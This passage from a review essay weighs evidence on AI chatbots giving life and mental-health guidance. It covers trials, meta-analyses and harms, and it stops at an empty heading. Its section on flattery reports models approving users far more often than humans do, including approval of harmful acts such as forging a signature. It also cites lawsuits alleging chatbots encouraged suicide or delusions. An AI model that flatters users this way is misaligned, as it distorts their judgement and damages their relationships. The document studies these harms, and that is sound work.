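Satisfaction is worth measuring because people won't return to a service that treats them rudely or ignores their question, but it is poor evidence that the advice helped. Most of the men who received help in the Cambridge-Somerville study remembered the programme fondly, though it had failed to keep them out of trouble. People can also rate advice highly because it contains many tips, as in the word-puzzle experiments, or because it flatters them, which a later section covers.

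Continued use can mislead in the same way. *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans* (Gausen, 2025), a talk on research at the AI Security Institute, describes long studies in which people sought more AI companionship while enjoying it less.

Many studies that seem to show AI giving better advice than humans measure only whether people approve of the advice. Howe, Fay and colleagues (2023), in *ChatGPT's advice is perceived as better than that of professional advice columnists*, took 50 questions from ten columns, such as *Dear Prudence*, and had GPT-4 answer them. They showed each of 404 online workers one question with the columnist's answer and GPT-4's, without saying who had written which. The readers tended to find GPT-4's answer more helpful, more empathetic and better overall.

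ChatGPT's answers were also about twice as long, averaging 281 words against 142. So the researchers repeated the survey with 401 people and answers of equal length, and readers again favored ChatGPT's answers. Yet 77% of readers in the first survey and 85% in the second said they would want a human to answer their own questions.

*When AI Gives Advice* (Kumar, Chahal and colleagues, 2026) set a higher standard for human advice by comparing AI answers with the most upvoted replies to 50 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask for help with self-discipline. The 161 raters worked in jobs that involve giving advice, such as teaching or human resources, and didn't know which answers came from AI. They preferred both GPT-4o and GPT-5 to the top human reply, and the gap grew when they imagined someone following each answer for several months.

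That last result is only a prediction of long-term benefit. The researchers did not ask the people who wrote the posts what they thought of the answers, or find out whether anyone became more disciplined. They acknowledge that they measured perceived quality, not changes in behaviour or well-being.

Relationship advice gives a similar result. In the first experiment in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (Festor, Snels and Kleinberg, 2026), 641 people rated advice to an imaginary friend facing a break-up. They rated the AI's advice 0.41 standard deviations higher than the human advice, whether or not the researchers had told them that AI wrote it.

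For short empathic replies in general, Shi and colleagues cite a pooled advantage for AI of d = 0.55, which means a randomly chosen AI reply would get a better rating than a randomly chosen human reply about 65% of the time. This effect size isn't comparable to the similar one for guided self-help, because it is based on how much people like a piece of text, while the self-help figure is based on how depressed or distressed people are weeks later.

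People with a problem of their own don't always react like outside readers. In two of Shi and colleagues' experiments, 944 people said whether they would rather talk to an AI or a human stranger. The researchers then randomly assigned them one or the other for a five-minute text chat about a recent emotional experience. People who wanted an AI and got one rated the conversation more highly than people who talked to a human. Those who wanted a human but got an AI mostly rated the conversation no higher than people who talked to a human, although they were somewhat more satisfied.

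| Study | Who rated | Was it their own problem? | Later effects on their lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Howe and colleagues | About 800 online workers | No | Not measured |
| Kumar and colleagues, both studies | 210 people in advice-giving jobs | No | Not measured |
| Festor and colleagues, both experiments | 1,141 online participants | No | Not measured |
| Shi and colleagues, five-minute chats | 944 people who had shared an experience | Yes | Not measured |

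Ratings of advice may partly reflect its style. *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues) suggests that AI does well because it uses a popular template, which includes paraphrasing what the person said and validating their feelings. In Kumar and colleagues' second study, an AI edited the top Reddit replies while trying to keep their message. The edited replies ranked best overall, but they also grew from an average of 113 words to 317. A version that stuck to raters' suggestions averaged 120 words and ranked last.

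Ratings by professionals can also mislead. In *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert*, clinicians couldn't tell GPT-4's answers from those of a newspaper's experts, but they rated answers higher when they thought an expert had written them. Professionals may still notice errors that others miss. *ChatGPT as a mental health advisory service* describes a study of questions about sleep in which the public found ChatGPT more helpful than specialists, but professionals found it less helpful. Raters can therefore help weed out bad advice before a trial, but the trial is still needed to show whether the remaining advice helps.

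### When to measure

A survey taken straight after a conversation shows how the conversation felt, which matters to someone who wanted comfort. It is little evidence of whether the advice helped, because nobody has had time to follow it. Some questionnaires don't make sense at that point. The PHQ-9 covers the past two weeks, so answers given after a 20-minute chat describe almost entirely the time before it.

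Early results can also mislead in either direction. In Luettgau and colleagues' trial, people who had discussed a problem felt slightly worse straight afterwards than those who had chatted about hobbies, but the difference had disappeared two to three weeks later. In *Brief self-affirmation intervention for adults with psoriasis for reducing anxiety and depression*, more people had clearly improved with the self-affirmation exercise than without it at first, but a month later the groups did not differ significantly.

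Three weeks is long enough for people to try simple advice, such as getting up at the same time every day or apologising to a friend, so a follow-up then can show whether they did it and whether any benefit outlasted the conversation. A three-week follow-up is too early to judge a resignation or a divorce. In Levitt's coin-toss study, the estimated benefit of making a major change was much larger after six months than after two. Gains from job-search help can instead appear in the first year and later disappear.

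A year is long enough to judge many decisions, but waiting that long weakens the evidence in other ways. Some people stop answering surveys, and those who still answer may be doing unusually well. Participants on a waiting list have usually received the help by then, so no untreated group remains for comparison. Other events during the year also make the effect of one conversation very hard to detect.

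How much people use the AI matters, as well as how long the study follows them. Akbulut and colleagues found that how useful people thought the AI was and how close they felt to it changed mainly with repeated conversations, whether or not the AI had information about the person. A trial of one conversation therefore can't show what happens to someone who asks a chatbot about every problem for a year.

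### A short set of outcomes for life guidance

Because testing many outcomes tends to produce some false results, researchers should choose one main outcome in advance. For life guidance, the best choice is probably progress on the person's own problem. A reasonable set would be:

- Progress on a problem that people describe before the researchers assign them to groups, measured after three weeks and six months. This works for a family quarrel as well as for a career decision.
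- The WHO-5 at the same times, because it lets researchers compare people with different problems and can show improvement in those who have no symptoms.
- The PHQ-9, mainly to compare how many people in each group deteriorate.
- Loneliness and time spent with friends, since a chatbot could solve a problem while weakening the relationships people will need for the next one.
- One observed behaviour in trials about a single topic, such as employment records in a trial of career advice, because people's own reports may be too generous.
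- Whether people followed the advice, and whether they regret the decision they made, to help explain the other results.

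## Does AI guidance help as much as the alternatives?

Chatbots designed to deliver therapy seem to reduce depression about as much as self-help programmes do. There is much less evidence on AI life guidance from general chatbots such as ChatGPT. In the largest trial, people who got such guidance from a chatbot were no better off a few weeks later than people who had talked to one about their hobbies. That is an odd comparison, because few people with a problem would otherwise have done that.

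### The AI Security Institute trial

Luettgau and colleagues, of the UK AI Security Institute and the company Limbic AI, have published several versions of their paper on this trial. In the 2025 version, 2,302 British adults talked to OpenAI's GPT-4o. In the August 2026 version, 6,474 talked to GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B or Google's Gemini 3 Pro. The researchers drew participants from the general population and did not select them for having a problem.

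1. Participants filled in questionnaires about their mood, sleep, health, work and social life. They also chose one area (health, careers or relationships) and answered questions about it.
2. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of nine kinds of 20-minute text conversation. In eight of them, the chatbot discussed the person's chosen area. In the ninth, the control, it discussed their hobbies or interests.
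3. Participants repeated the questionnaires straight afterwards.
4. Two to three weeks later they filled them in again and said whether they had followed any advice from the conversation.

The eight advice conversations differed in whether the chatbot was told to emphasize safety, whether it was asked to give specific and practical advice, and whether it could see what the person had said about themselves in the questionnaires.

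In the 2026 version, between 74.6% and 79.3% of people in the advice groups said they had followed the advice, compared with 55.4% of the hobby group, according to 山下's *AIに人生相談、約8割が言われた通り行動 でも幸福度上がらず 英研究機関が6000人調査* (2026). More than 65% followed advice even on matters with serious consequences. Yet two to three weeks later, the advice groups had no meaningful advantage in well-being. According to ぱふぅ家のホームページ, the result was the same for all three AI models.

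The 2025 version better shows how small any benefit must have been. It combines ten questionnaires into a single well-being score. At the follow-up, the advice groups had gained 0.02 points less than the hobby group, with a 95% interval from 0.07 less to 0.04 more. Such scores usually have a standard deviation of about 1, so the result all but rules out an advantage of more than about 0.04 standard deviations over talking about hobbies. Few of the trials described so far are as precise. About 95% of participants returned for the follow-up, whereas self-help trials often lose a quarter or more.

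Giving the chatbot personal details made a small difference. With them, 77.7% of people followed its advice, compared with 73.6% without them. Well-being at the follow-up was also 0.05 points higher than with impersonal advice. But it was no higher than in the hobby group, so the details may only have offset the slight drawback of dwelling on a problem. The chatbot had little more than each person's age, circumstances and questionnaire answers. One with access to a year of conversations might do better, but the trial can't show whether it would.

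### What the hobby conversation can and can't show

The control group got as much time and attention from a chatbot as the other participants. This is a neutral conversation control, of the kind described earlier, so the study tests only whether discussing a personal problem with an AI system helps more than discussing something pleasant with one. It doesn't compare AI guidance with doing nothing, or with advice from a friend, a book or a counsellor.

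The control conversations weren't entirely neutral either. When people talked about hobbies, the chatbot still made about 0.4 suggestions per exchange, and more than half of the group acted on them. A suggestion to pick up the guitar again, for example, could improve someone's mood as much as advice about a difficult boss. In the 2025 version, people who followed hobby advice gained 0.17 points more by the follow-up than people who ignored it, compared with a gap of 0.11 for personal advice. As with the ratings described earlier, neither gap shows that the advice worked.

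So the result could mean that both conversations did nothing lasting or that both helped equally. The first is more likely. Average well-being rose after the conversations but returned to roughly its starting level in both groups. Because the researchers hadn't picked people at a low point, there is little reason to think the participants' well-being would have fallen if they had talked to nobody. A third group that only filled in the questionnaires would have shown which explanation was right.

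Overall well-being is also a blunt measure of whether advice solved a particular problem. Participants in the trial answered a more direct question, whether the advice they followed had made them feel better, and the answers were about the same in both groups. But they weren't asked to name a problem at the start and say later whether it had improved, so the advice may have solved problems without making people noticeably happier.

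The researchers studied only one conversation per person. Most self-help programmes take weeks, and a grandmother on a Friendship Bench sees the same patient up to six times. Twenty minutes of advice from a person or a machine probably wouldn't raise the average well-being of the general population for weeks. The trial is good evidence against large, lasting benefits from a single chat, but weak evidence about someone who returns to a chatbot every few days as a problem develops.

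### Did anyone get worse?

Averages can hide people who were harmed, so Luettgau and colleagues also counted how many people got worse. They used two-question versions of the depression and anxiety questionnaires, each scored from 0 to 6. They counted a rise of at least 2 points as deterioration, and also counted people who went from below 3 to 3 or above, the usual threshold for a possible disorder.

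By these measures, about 6% to 8% of people got worse in each condition, including the hobby group. On a scale this short, someone can rise by 2 points by changing one answer from "several days" to "nearly every day", so some of this is ordinary variation.

The similar rates are only partly reassuring. About 240 people in the 2025 hobby group completed the follow-up. If 7% of them (about 17 people) got worse, the margin of error on the difference between the hobby group and everyone else is roughly 3.4 percentage points, so personal advice could make an extra 3 people in 100 worse without the trial detecting it. The trial also can't show whether talking to a chatbot is harmful, because every participant talked to one.

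The chatbots were safer than those the public uses because a second AI model checked each reply before the participant saw it. If it flagged the reply as harmful, the chatbot had to write another. The researchers had trained this filter on about 6,300 pieces of advice rated by clinicians, career coaches and family counsellors. In the 2026 version, the filter flagged 0.33% of replies, according to ぱふぅ家のホームページ. Without it, 73 people, or 1.1% of the participants, might have seen at least one harmful reply.

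Whether advice is harmful is partly a matter of opinion. The professionals often disagreed, so the researchers discarded some of the ratings. In the 2025 version, telling the chatbot to emphasise safety did not clearly change how often it wrote something the filter would catch.

### Chatbots against no help

A small trial provides the most direct comparison between ordinary ChatGPT and no help. Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, randomly assigned 147 English-speaking adults to one of three groups for three weeks:

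- 60 people talked to ChatGPT three times a week, for at least ten minutes, about whatever was bothering them.
- 44 people used ChatMind, a therapy app that asks about the person's problem and hopes, then helps them find a small step that would improve things.
- 43 people only filled in questionnaires, and agreed not to use a chatbot for psychological help.

Scores on the PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire, fell 2.5 points more with ChatGPT than in the control group (effect size 0.44) and 2.7 points more with ChatMind (0.47). An effect size of 0.44 means that a randomly chosen ChatGPT user has about a 62% chance of a better score than a randomly chosen member of the control group.

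That result is encouraging for something so cheap, but there are several reasons to doubt it. The 95% confidence interval for ChatGPT runs from 0.06 to 0.82, which is almost nothing to more than most therapies achieve. The researchers did not plan this comparison in advance or correct it for the number of outcomes they tested. On a second depression scale, which also covers how much depression interferes with daily life, the effect for the same people was only 0.12, which could easily be due to chance. Neither chatbot clearly improved anxiety or well-being.

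More than a third of participants did not answer the final questionnaire. The participants also liked AI to begin with. Many people who distrust chatbots would not have answered an advertisement for this trial, and among those who joined, the more enthusiastic were more likely to stay until the end. Everyone had also been promised access to ChatMind after the three weeks, so the control group was effectively on a waiting list, and comparisons with waiting lists tend to make programmes look better.

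ChatMind and plain ChatGPT produced nearly the same results, but the groups were too small to show that they work equally well. The confidence interval for the difference on the PHQ-9 includes an advantage of about 0.4 for either. ChatGPT seemed easier to stick with. About 62% of its users reported completing all nine conversations, while 39% of ChatMind's users completed their sessions. Part of that gap may arise because the researchers tracked ChatMind use through the app but relied on ChatGPT users' own reports.

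A better-known trial found a larger effect. Heinz and colleagues (2025) tested Therabot, a chatbot from Dartmouth College in the United States that was trained for therapy and generates its own replies. They recruited 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder, and put about half on a waiting list. The effect on depression was about 0.85 after four weeks, when the programme ended, and 0.90 after eight.

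Therabot's effect is about as large as the average effect of human therapy in trials with waiting lists (0.95). But its users had symptoms serious enough to leave a lot of room for improvement, and researchers monitored the conversations so they could step in. Someone who asks ChatGPT about a bad week is using a general-purpose chatbot, without researchers monitoring the conversation.

### What the meta-analyses found

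Several meta-analyses have pooled trials of therapy chatbots. *Efficacy, User Engagement, and Acceptability of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Oriented Psychological Chatbots* (Gong, Yao and colleagues, 2026) covered 29 randomised trials of chatbots that teach cognitive behavioural therapy to adults with at least mild symptoms. The largest effect was on depression, at 0.55 at the end of the programme, compared with 0.26 for anxiety. At later follow-ups, the effect on depression was 0.32, and the effect on anxiety was no longer clearly different from zero.

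The results varied so much that the average is a poor guide to any one chatbot. The confidence interval around 0.55 runs from 0.40 to 0.70, but it reflects only the uncertainty about the average. Gong and colleagues also estimate where the true effect would fall in a new setting, and this prediction interval runs from a benefit of 1.23 to a harm of 0.13. If true effects follow a bell curve, about one setting in seven would have a benefit below 0.2. They rated the certainty of the evidence as low or very low, mainly because many trials had a high risk of bias and the results were inconsistent.

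*The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots* (Yuan, Dong and colleagues, 2026) used stricter criteria and included only ten trials, with 1,301 participants. The effect was 0.40 for depression and almost exactly zero for anxiety. Five trials gave the control group a book or e-book, a realistic alternative for someone with a low mood. Three used a waiting list and two used ordinary care.

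The five trials that compared chatbots with self-help books had only 312 participants in total, so they are weak evidence that chatbots work better. The books also varied. In the first trial of Woebot, the control group got a government guide to depression in students, which explains what depression is but, unlike *Feeling Good*, doesn't take readers through weeks of exercises. A chatbot could do better than a guide like this and still be no better than a good workbook.

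Older reviews give a similar range. *The use of chatbots as interventions for mental health conditions* (Tieu, Agyapong-Opoku and Agyapong, 2026) summarised 14 systematic reviews. One review of 32 studies and 6,089 participants found effects of 0.29 for both depression and anxiety, but no significant long-term effect. Another, limited to young people, found 0.61 for depression and 0.06 for anxiety. Tieu and colleagues concluded that chatbots may bring short-term benefits, but that too few studies were long-term or compared chatbots with ordinary therapy.

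Chatbots may help with depression but not always with anxiety because they rely too much on talk, an explanation suggested in the review of young people. An effective treatment for many anxieties is to face the feared situation repeatedly, and text messages may not be enough to get a person onto a bus or into a crowded room. However, the anxiety results vary too much between reviews to be sure that chatbots help less with anxiety than with depression.

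Most of the chatbots in these meta-analyses work differently from the ones people now use for life guidance. In eight of the ten trials Yuan and colleagues reviewed, the chatbot selected its replies from prepared text. Like an interactive workbook, such a chatbot can only say what its designers wrote, so it can't discuss the details of a user's marriage. ChatGPT can discuss those details, but it can also give advice that no therapist has checked.

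### AI against another person

Few trials compare AI with human help over several weeks, and most of the evidence comes from short experiments. In two experiments by Shi and colleagues, people spent five minutes telling either an AI system or a human stranger about an emotional experience. The AI was GPT-4o in one experiment and Claude Opus 4.6 in the other. People rated AI support as better overall only if they had chosen AI beforehand.

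Differences in the replies don't seem to explain this. The researchers used another AI model to score how empathetic the AI's messages were, and the scores were no different for people who had wanted an AI than for people who hadn't. The same sort of reply apparently felt better to people who had wanted an AI. People who choose a chatbot may therefore enjoy it more than people who use one because they can't reach anybody else.

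The strangers were a weak comparison because they were other participants with no training, told only to be supportive. People who had asked for a human and got one felt less supported than they had expected. When participants could choose between an AI and a stranger, 70% chose the AI in the first experiment and 63% in the second. In a separate study by the same researchers, more people preferred a human for personal matters, but the question didn't specify a stranger, so they may have been thinking of a friend or a therapist.

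Shi and colleagues also found that after a single conversation, 70% of those who had talked to an AI said they would choose one over a stranger in future, compared with 46% of those who had talked to a person. But the researchers didn't check whether either conversation left people better off a week later, so these experiments can't show which kind of support did more good.

*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Cheung, 2026) included a no-advice group, which the British trial lacked. Participants decided how to make a donation after discussing it with an AI chatbot, discussing it with another person, or getting no advice. Participants found the AI more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, but also more sycophantic. In the chat records, the AI offered more facts and gave more reasons for its recommendations. However, donations were similar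 in all three groups.

This casts some doubt on how much the chatbots in the British trial influenced people. When three-quarters of participants say they followed advice to exercise more or talk to their manager, some of them would have done so anyway, and only a comparison with people who got no advice can show how many. But a decision about donating is a poor stand-in for a personal problem, because people may already know what they think about giving to charity, while someone who asks for help with insomnia has usually run out of ideas.

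### Would newer models do better?

All of these trials used models that their makers have since replaced. Kuta and colleagues' participants used GPT-4o and, after reaching their free limit, the smaller GPT-4o-mini. The 2025 British trial used a version of GPT-4o from May 2024. Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 are more recent, but neither is its maker's latest model. Research on people's lives will always lag behind the latest models, because a trial with a one-year follow-up can't have results for a model released six months ago.

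A model's general capability may not matter much here. Gemini 3 Pro is far more capable than Llama 3.3 70B at most tasks, but people who took its advice were no better off. Kumar and colleagues found that raters put GPT-4o's advice ahead of the newer GPT-5's on every measure except sycophancy. If the main limit is how much one conversation can do for someone, cleverer advice won't help much.

Newer chatbots could still do better in ways these trials didn't test. They can remember earlier conversations, so a user could report that a plan failed and get a different one, as a lay counsellor's patients can.

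### The figures side by side

The table lists the main results. Positive numbers mean the group that received help did better. All effects are on depression unless otherwise noted.

| Help | Compared with | People | When measured | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unguided self-help | Waiting list | Adults with symptoms of depression | End of programme | 0.71 |
| Unguided self-help | Usual care | Adults with symptoms of depression | End of programme | 0.2 to 0.35 |
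| Unguided self-help, all trials | Mixed | Adults with symptoms of depression | End of programme | 0.53 |
| Peer support | Usual care | People with depression | Varied | 0.59 |
| Lay counsellors | Waiting list | Mostly trauma survivors in Africa and Asia | Varied | 0.65 (mostly post-traumatic stress) |
| Lay counsellors | Enhanced usual care | Varied groups in Africa and Asia | Varied | 0.31 (various symptoms) |
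| Therabot | Waiting list | Adults with depression, anxiety or risk of an eating disorder | 4 weeks | About 0.85 |
| ChatMind (Kuta and colleagues) | Questionnaires only, app promised later | Adults not in psychiatric treatment | 3 weeks | 0.47 |
| ChatGPT (Kuta and colleagues) | Questionnaires only, app promised later | Adults not in psychiatric treatment | 3 weeks | 0.44 |
| Therapy chatbots (Gong and colleagues) | Mixed | Adults with at least mild symptoms | End of programme | 0.55 |
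| Therapy chatbots (Yuan and colleagues) | Books, waiting list or usual care | Adults with mild or more serious symptoms | End of programme | 0.40 |
| General chatbots, one conversation (Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) | Chatbot conversation about hobbies | British general population | 2 to 3 weeks | −0.02 (well-being) |

The fairest comparison is between the two large averages with mixed control groups, 0.53 for unguided self-help and 0.55 for therapy chatbots. Both come from adults with symptoms, measured at the end of a programme, and may include some of the same trials. Most of the chatbots taught the same therapy as the self-help programmes, and the similar averages suggest that delivering a self-help programme as a chat makes little difference to how well it works. Publication bias has probably made both averages too high.

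The waiting-list results for self-help, Therabot, ChatMind and ChatGPT are also roughly comparable, since they all measure depression over a few weeks. Some of the chatbot figures are above the self-help figure of 0.71 and some are below it, and the interval for ChatGPT includes it. But Kuta and colleagues' trial did not require participants to have symptoms of depression, so they may have had less to gain than people in the other trials.

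The lay counsellors' results can't be compared with the chatbots' in this way. Most of the counsellors' patients had been through war or other trauma, and their trials mainly measured different symptoms from the chatbot trials. Peer support has a higher figure than unguided self-help when each is compared with usual care, but none of the chatbot results in the table comes from a comparison with usual care alone. To find out whether a chatbot is as good as a trained counsellor or a peer, researchers would have to assign similar people to one or the other, as SUMMIT did with specialists and non-specialists.

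The −0.02 in the last row is the difference between two conversations with the same chatbots, so it shouldn't be compared with the other rows. It doesn't show that life guidance from a general chatbot is far worse than a self-help book. If researchers compared readers of one self-help book with a control group that read another, they would probably also get a number close to zero.

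## Does AI guidance do harm that the alternatives do not?

Friends, books and lay helpers all do some harm, so a harm counts against AI life guidance only if chatbots cause more of it than whatever people would have used instead. The main suspected harms are flattery, reliance on chatbots, loneliness and rare disasters such as suicides. Researchers have run good experiments on flattery, but they know very little about how often chatbots contribute to disasters.

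### Flattery

Sycophancy is an AI system's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or the users' interests. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured it in 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude, Gemini and Llama. They gave the models 3,027 requests for advice that people had also answered. They then used another AI model to pick out the answers that explicitly approved or disapproved of what the asker had done or planned to do.

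Among those answers, humans approved 39% of the time and the models about 87% on average, a gap of 48 percentage points. Even the least sycophantic model was 38 points above the human figure, according to The Decoder. Cheng and colleagues summarise their results as AI approving "49% more often", which makes the gap sound smaller than it is, because 87% is more than twice 39%.

The study also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, using only posts where the forum had decided that the poster was in the wrong. The models took the poster's side in 51% of these cases. When users described harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature, the models approved 47% of the time.

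Cheng and colleagues tested how flattery affects people in three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined being in a conflict and read one reply. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with an AI system for eight rounds. Half got a model that took their side, and half got one that disapproved of what they had done. The table shows how much higher or lower people scored with the flattering model, on seven-point scales.

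| | Imagined conflict (first experiment) | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling in the right | +2.07 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −0.49 |
| Rating of the answer's quality | +0.64 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.45 |
| Willingness to ask it again | +0.83 | +0.61 |

People preferred the adviser that made them less willing to apologise. When participants wrote to the other person, 75% of those who had received disapproving answers apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received flattering ones.

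These experiments compared flattery with disapproval, so criticism may have caused part of the gap by making people more willing to apologise. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) compared flattery with neutral answers among 1,099 people. After one conversation, flattery did not make people blame the other person more or consider their point of view less. Cheng and colleagues also measured intentions straight afterwards, so nobody knows how many of the real relationships suffered. Some participants may have been right about their conflict and so had less to apologise for.

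### Friends take sides too

According to an earlier version of the paper by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), the human answers in the comparison came from top-voted Reddit replies and professional advice columnists. These were strangers, who had little to lose by being blunt. A friend usually wants to stay friends and has often heard only one side of the story. The study did not measure how often friends approve, so it can't show that chatbots flatter people more than their friends do.

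People may even want friends to take their side. Ibrahim and colleagues asked 228 people what they would want from a conversation about a personal problem, either with someone close to them or with an AI system. Those asked about someone close to them rated validation as more important, by 0.64 standard deviations.

Flattery from a person is probably just as bad for someone's judgement. In one of Cheng and colleagues' experiments, 801 people read AI-written replies, but the researchers told some of them that a person had written the reply. The effect of flattery on judgement did not clearly differ between the two groups, and people trusted the replies more when they thought a person had written them. A friend's advantage must therefore come from flattering less often, or from things a chatbot can't easily do. A friend may know the other person involved, hear that person's side a week later,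 or lose patience with a repeated complaint.

Trained lay counsellors are better protected against taking sides, because they follow a written plan and a supervisor reviews their work. A self-help book can encourage readers to think well of themselves, but it contains no assurance that a particular reader was right to stop speaking to her sister.

Flattery may matter more when it is repeated. In a three-week trial with 1,364 Americans, Ibrahim and colleagues had people discuss personal dilemmas with a flattering, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or use no AI. Those using AI had 12 conversations, mostly about doing something that might be unwise, such as ending a friendship. By the end, people with the flattering version were less satisfied with their real social lives than those with the neutral one (5.51 compared with 5.70 on a seven-point scale, an effect size of 0.20). They did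 not spend less time with others, and their mood was no worse.

The drop in satisfaction seems to have come from comparing people with the chatbot. Participants who got the neutral version felt clearly better understood by people than by AI, while those who got the flattering version felt almost equally understood by both. In a separate study, 500 people tried all three versions without labels, and 55% wanted to continue with the flattering one. Those who did tended to say it understood them best, but they were no more likely than others to say it gave the most useful advice.

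### Reliance and loneliness

In the 28-day trial mentioned earlier, researchers from MIT and OpenAI asked people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned participants to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or whatever they liked, and to use text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice. The final analysis covered 981 people.

In the 28-day trial, neither the topic nor the voice significantly affected loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot or problematic use. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether using one is worse than not using one. People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse results, but lonely people may have more reason to use it. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (Diel, Torous and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of 3,843 adolescents that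 is consistent with this explanation. Anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on chatbots, but dependence did not predict later anxiety or depression.

A 2026 analysis of the same trial by Shi and colleagues did find a difference between topics. Before and after the 28 days, participants said whether they would choose to talk about personal issues with AI, and whether they would choose to do so with a human. They could choose both.

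| Assigned topic | Would choose AI, before and after | Would choose a human, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Open-ended | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |

The shift is large for five minutes a day, though most people who had discussed personal topics would still choose a human. The researchers asked about preferences but did not check whom people later confided in. They also analysed fewer than half of the 2,539 people who enrolled, mainly because many skipped tasks or surveys.

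In the five-minute experiments described earlier, people who had talked to a stranger were less likely to choose AI next time than people who had talked to an AI. People seem to go back to whatever they have just tried, whether that was a person or an AI, which favours chatbots because they are always available.

Developers are also making chatbots more personal, which could strengthen the attachment. In a five-day study of relationship advice, Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared a chatbot that remembered earlier conversations with one that had a profile of the user based on a long questionnaire and one that knew nothing about the user. Personalisation did not make people feel closer to the chatbot, but the amount they revealed about themselves grew faster when it remembered earlier conversations.

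After the five days, people whose chatbot had a memory, or had no information about them, were less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances and experts for advice. People whose chatbot had a profile of them from a questionnaire did not become less comfortable asking friends or experts. The researchers suggest that a chatbot with a profile feels more like a machine and so is less of a substitute for a person, but this is a guess. It is also unclear whether the conversations caused the drop at all, because the study had no comparison group that went without a chatbot.

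The most direct evidence comes from an experiment in which Zhao, Wang and colleagues paid 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day (*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, 2026). Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group, which also saw more people in person. Two weeks after the experiment, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations. There was no clear effect on mood or general well-being.

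An effect of 0.10 is very small. A randomly chosen person from the two-week group would be less lonely than a randomly chosen person from the other group about 53% of the time. The effect may also have little to do with life guidance, because only 3% of the participants' conversations were about relationships or personal reflection. Some participants said they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues for help when they were without AI. Self-help books could also replace conversations with friends, but few people consult a book several times a day.

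Chatbots may do harm mainly by taking the place of something better. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a study in which 296 new university students spent two weeks either texting another student, chatting with a supportive AI "friend" or writing one sentence a day in a journal. Only those who texted a student became less lonely, and the chatbot did no better than the journal. Using the chatbot was therefore a loss for students who would otherwise have texted a classmate, but not for those who would otherwise have talked to nobody. One of the researchers told 404 Media that people feel less lonely straight after talking to AI, which may hide the loss from them.

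Long-term evidence is weaker and mostly concerns companionship rather than advice. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users of Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, for about a year. Sustained companionship predicted lower well-being, but only 439 of the 1,182 participants answered the second survey, and participants chose for themselves whether to use the app.

People can come to depend on human helpers too. McCord suspected that the boys in the Cambridge-Somerville study had come to depend on their counsellors, who then stopped visiting. When a company closes a chatbot, however, all its users lose it on the same day. Diel and colleagues describe interviews with 58 users of Soulmate, a companion chatbot, who compared its shutdown to the death of a loved one.

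### Rare and severe harm

Diel and colleagues reviewed 119 papers on how chatbots might harm mental health. They list 22 kinds of harm, from bad advice in a crisis to emotional manipulation, but the list comes from 32 papers that contain arguments rather than data. Nobody knows how often most of these harms happen or how badly they affect people.

Another 29 papers studied chatbots as mental health support, and 18 of those tested replies to invented cases. Such tests show that a chatbot can respond badly to someone who is suicidal, but not how often real users get such replies or whether they act on them. Only two of the 29 examined conversations between patients and chatbots. Only seven papers covered delusions, and six of those were theoretical. The seventh used simulated users and found that chatbots reinforced delusional beliefs to varying degrees, especially when the user only hinted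 at them. The review deliberately left out benefits, so it can't show whether chatbots do more harm than good.

The 32 papers mention loss of privacy more often than any other harm. A friend may gossip and a chatbot company may store every word, but a book can't reveal what its reader is worried about. Diel and colleagues point out that general chatbots don't have to protect what users tell them as strictly as American law requires for medical records. Yet participants in Shi and colleagues' studies expected an AI system to keep their secrets slightly better than a human stranger would.

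Company data can show how many vulnerable people use a chatbot. OpenAI estimates that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users show signs of heightened emotional attachment to it, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Diel and colleagues report a similar share, more than a million people, with signs of severe distress such as suicidal thoughts. These figures don't show that ChatGPT made anyone worse. Far more than 0.15% of callers to a suicide helpline would show signs of distress, but that wouldn't mean the helpline had caused it.

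In November 2025, OpenAI faced seven lawsuits claiming that ChatGPT had driven people to suicide or delusions, according to an Associated Press report listed in *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (2026). A lawsuit can make a whole conversation public, and so prove that a chatbot encouraged someone to hurt themselves or that a safeguard failed. It can't show how common such conversations are, and it is hard to prove what the person would have done otherwise. Lawsuits also leave out cases where a chatbot talked someone out of suicide. Conversations with friends rarely leave a transcript, so disastrous advice from a friend seldom becomes public.

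Research on older kinds of digital help has similar gaps. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of adverse events in clinical trials* (2024) found that only 55 of 171 trials of mental health apps reported whether any adverse events had occurred.

### Tessa

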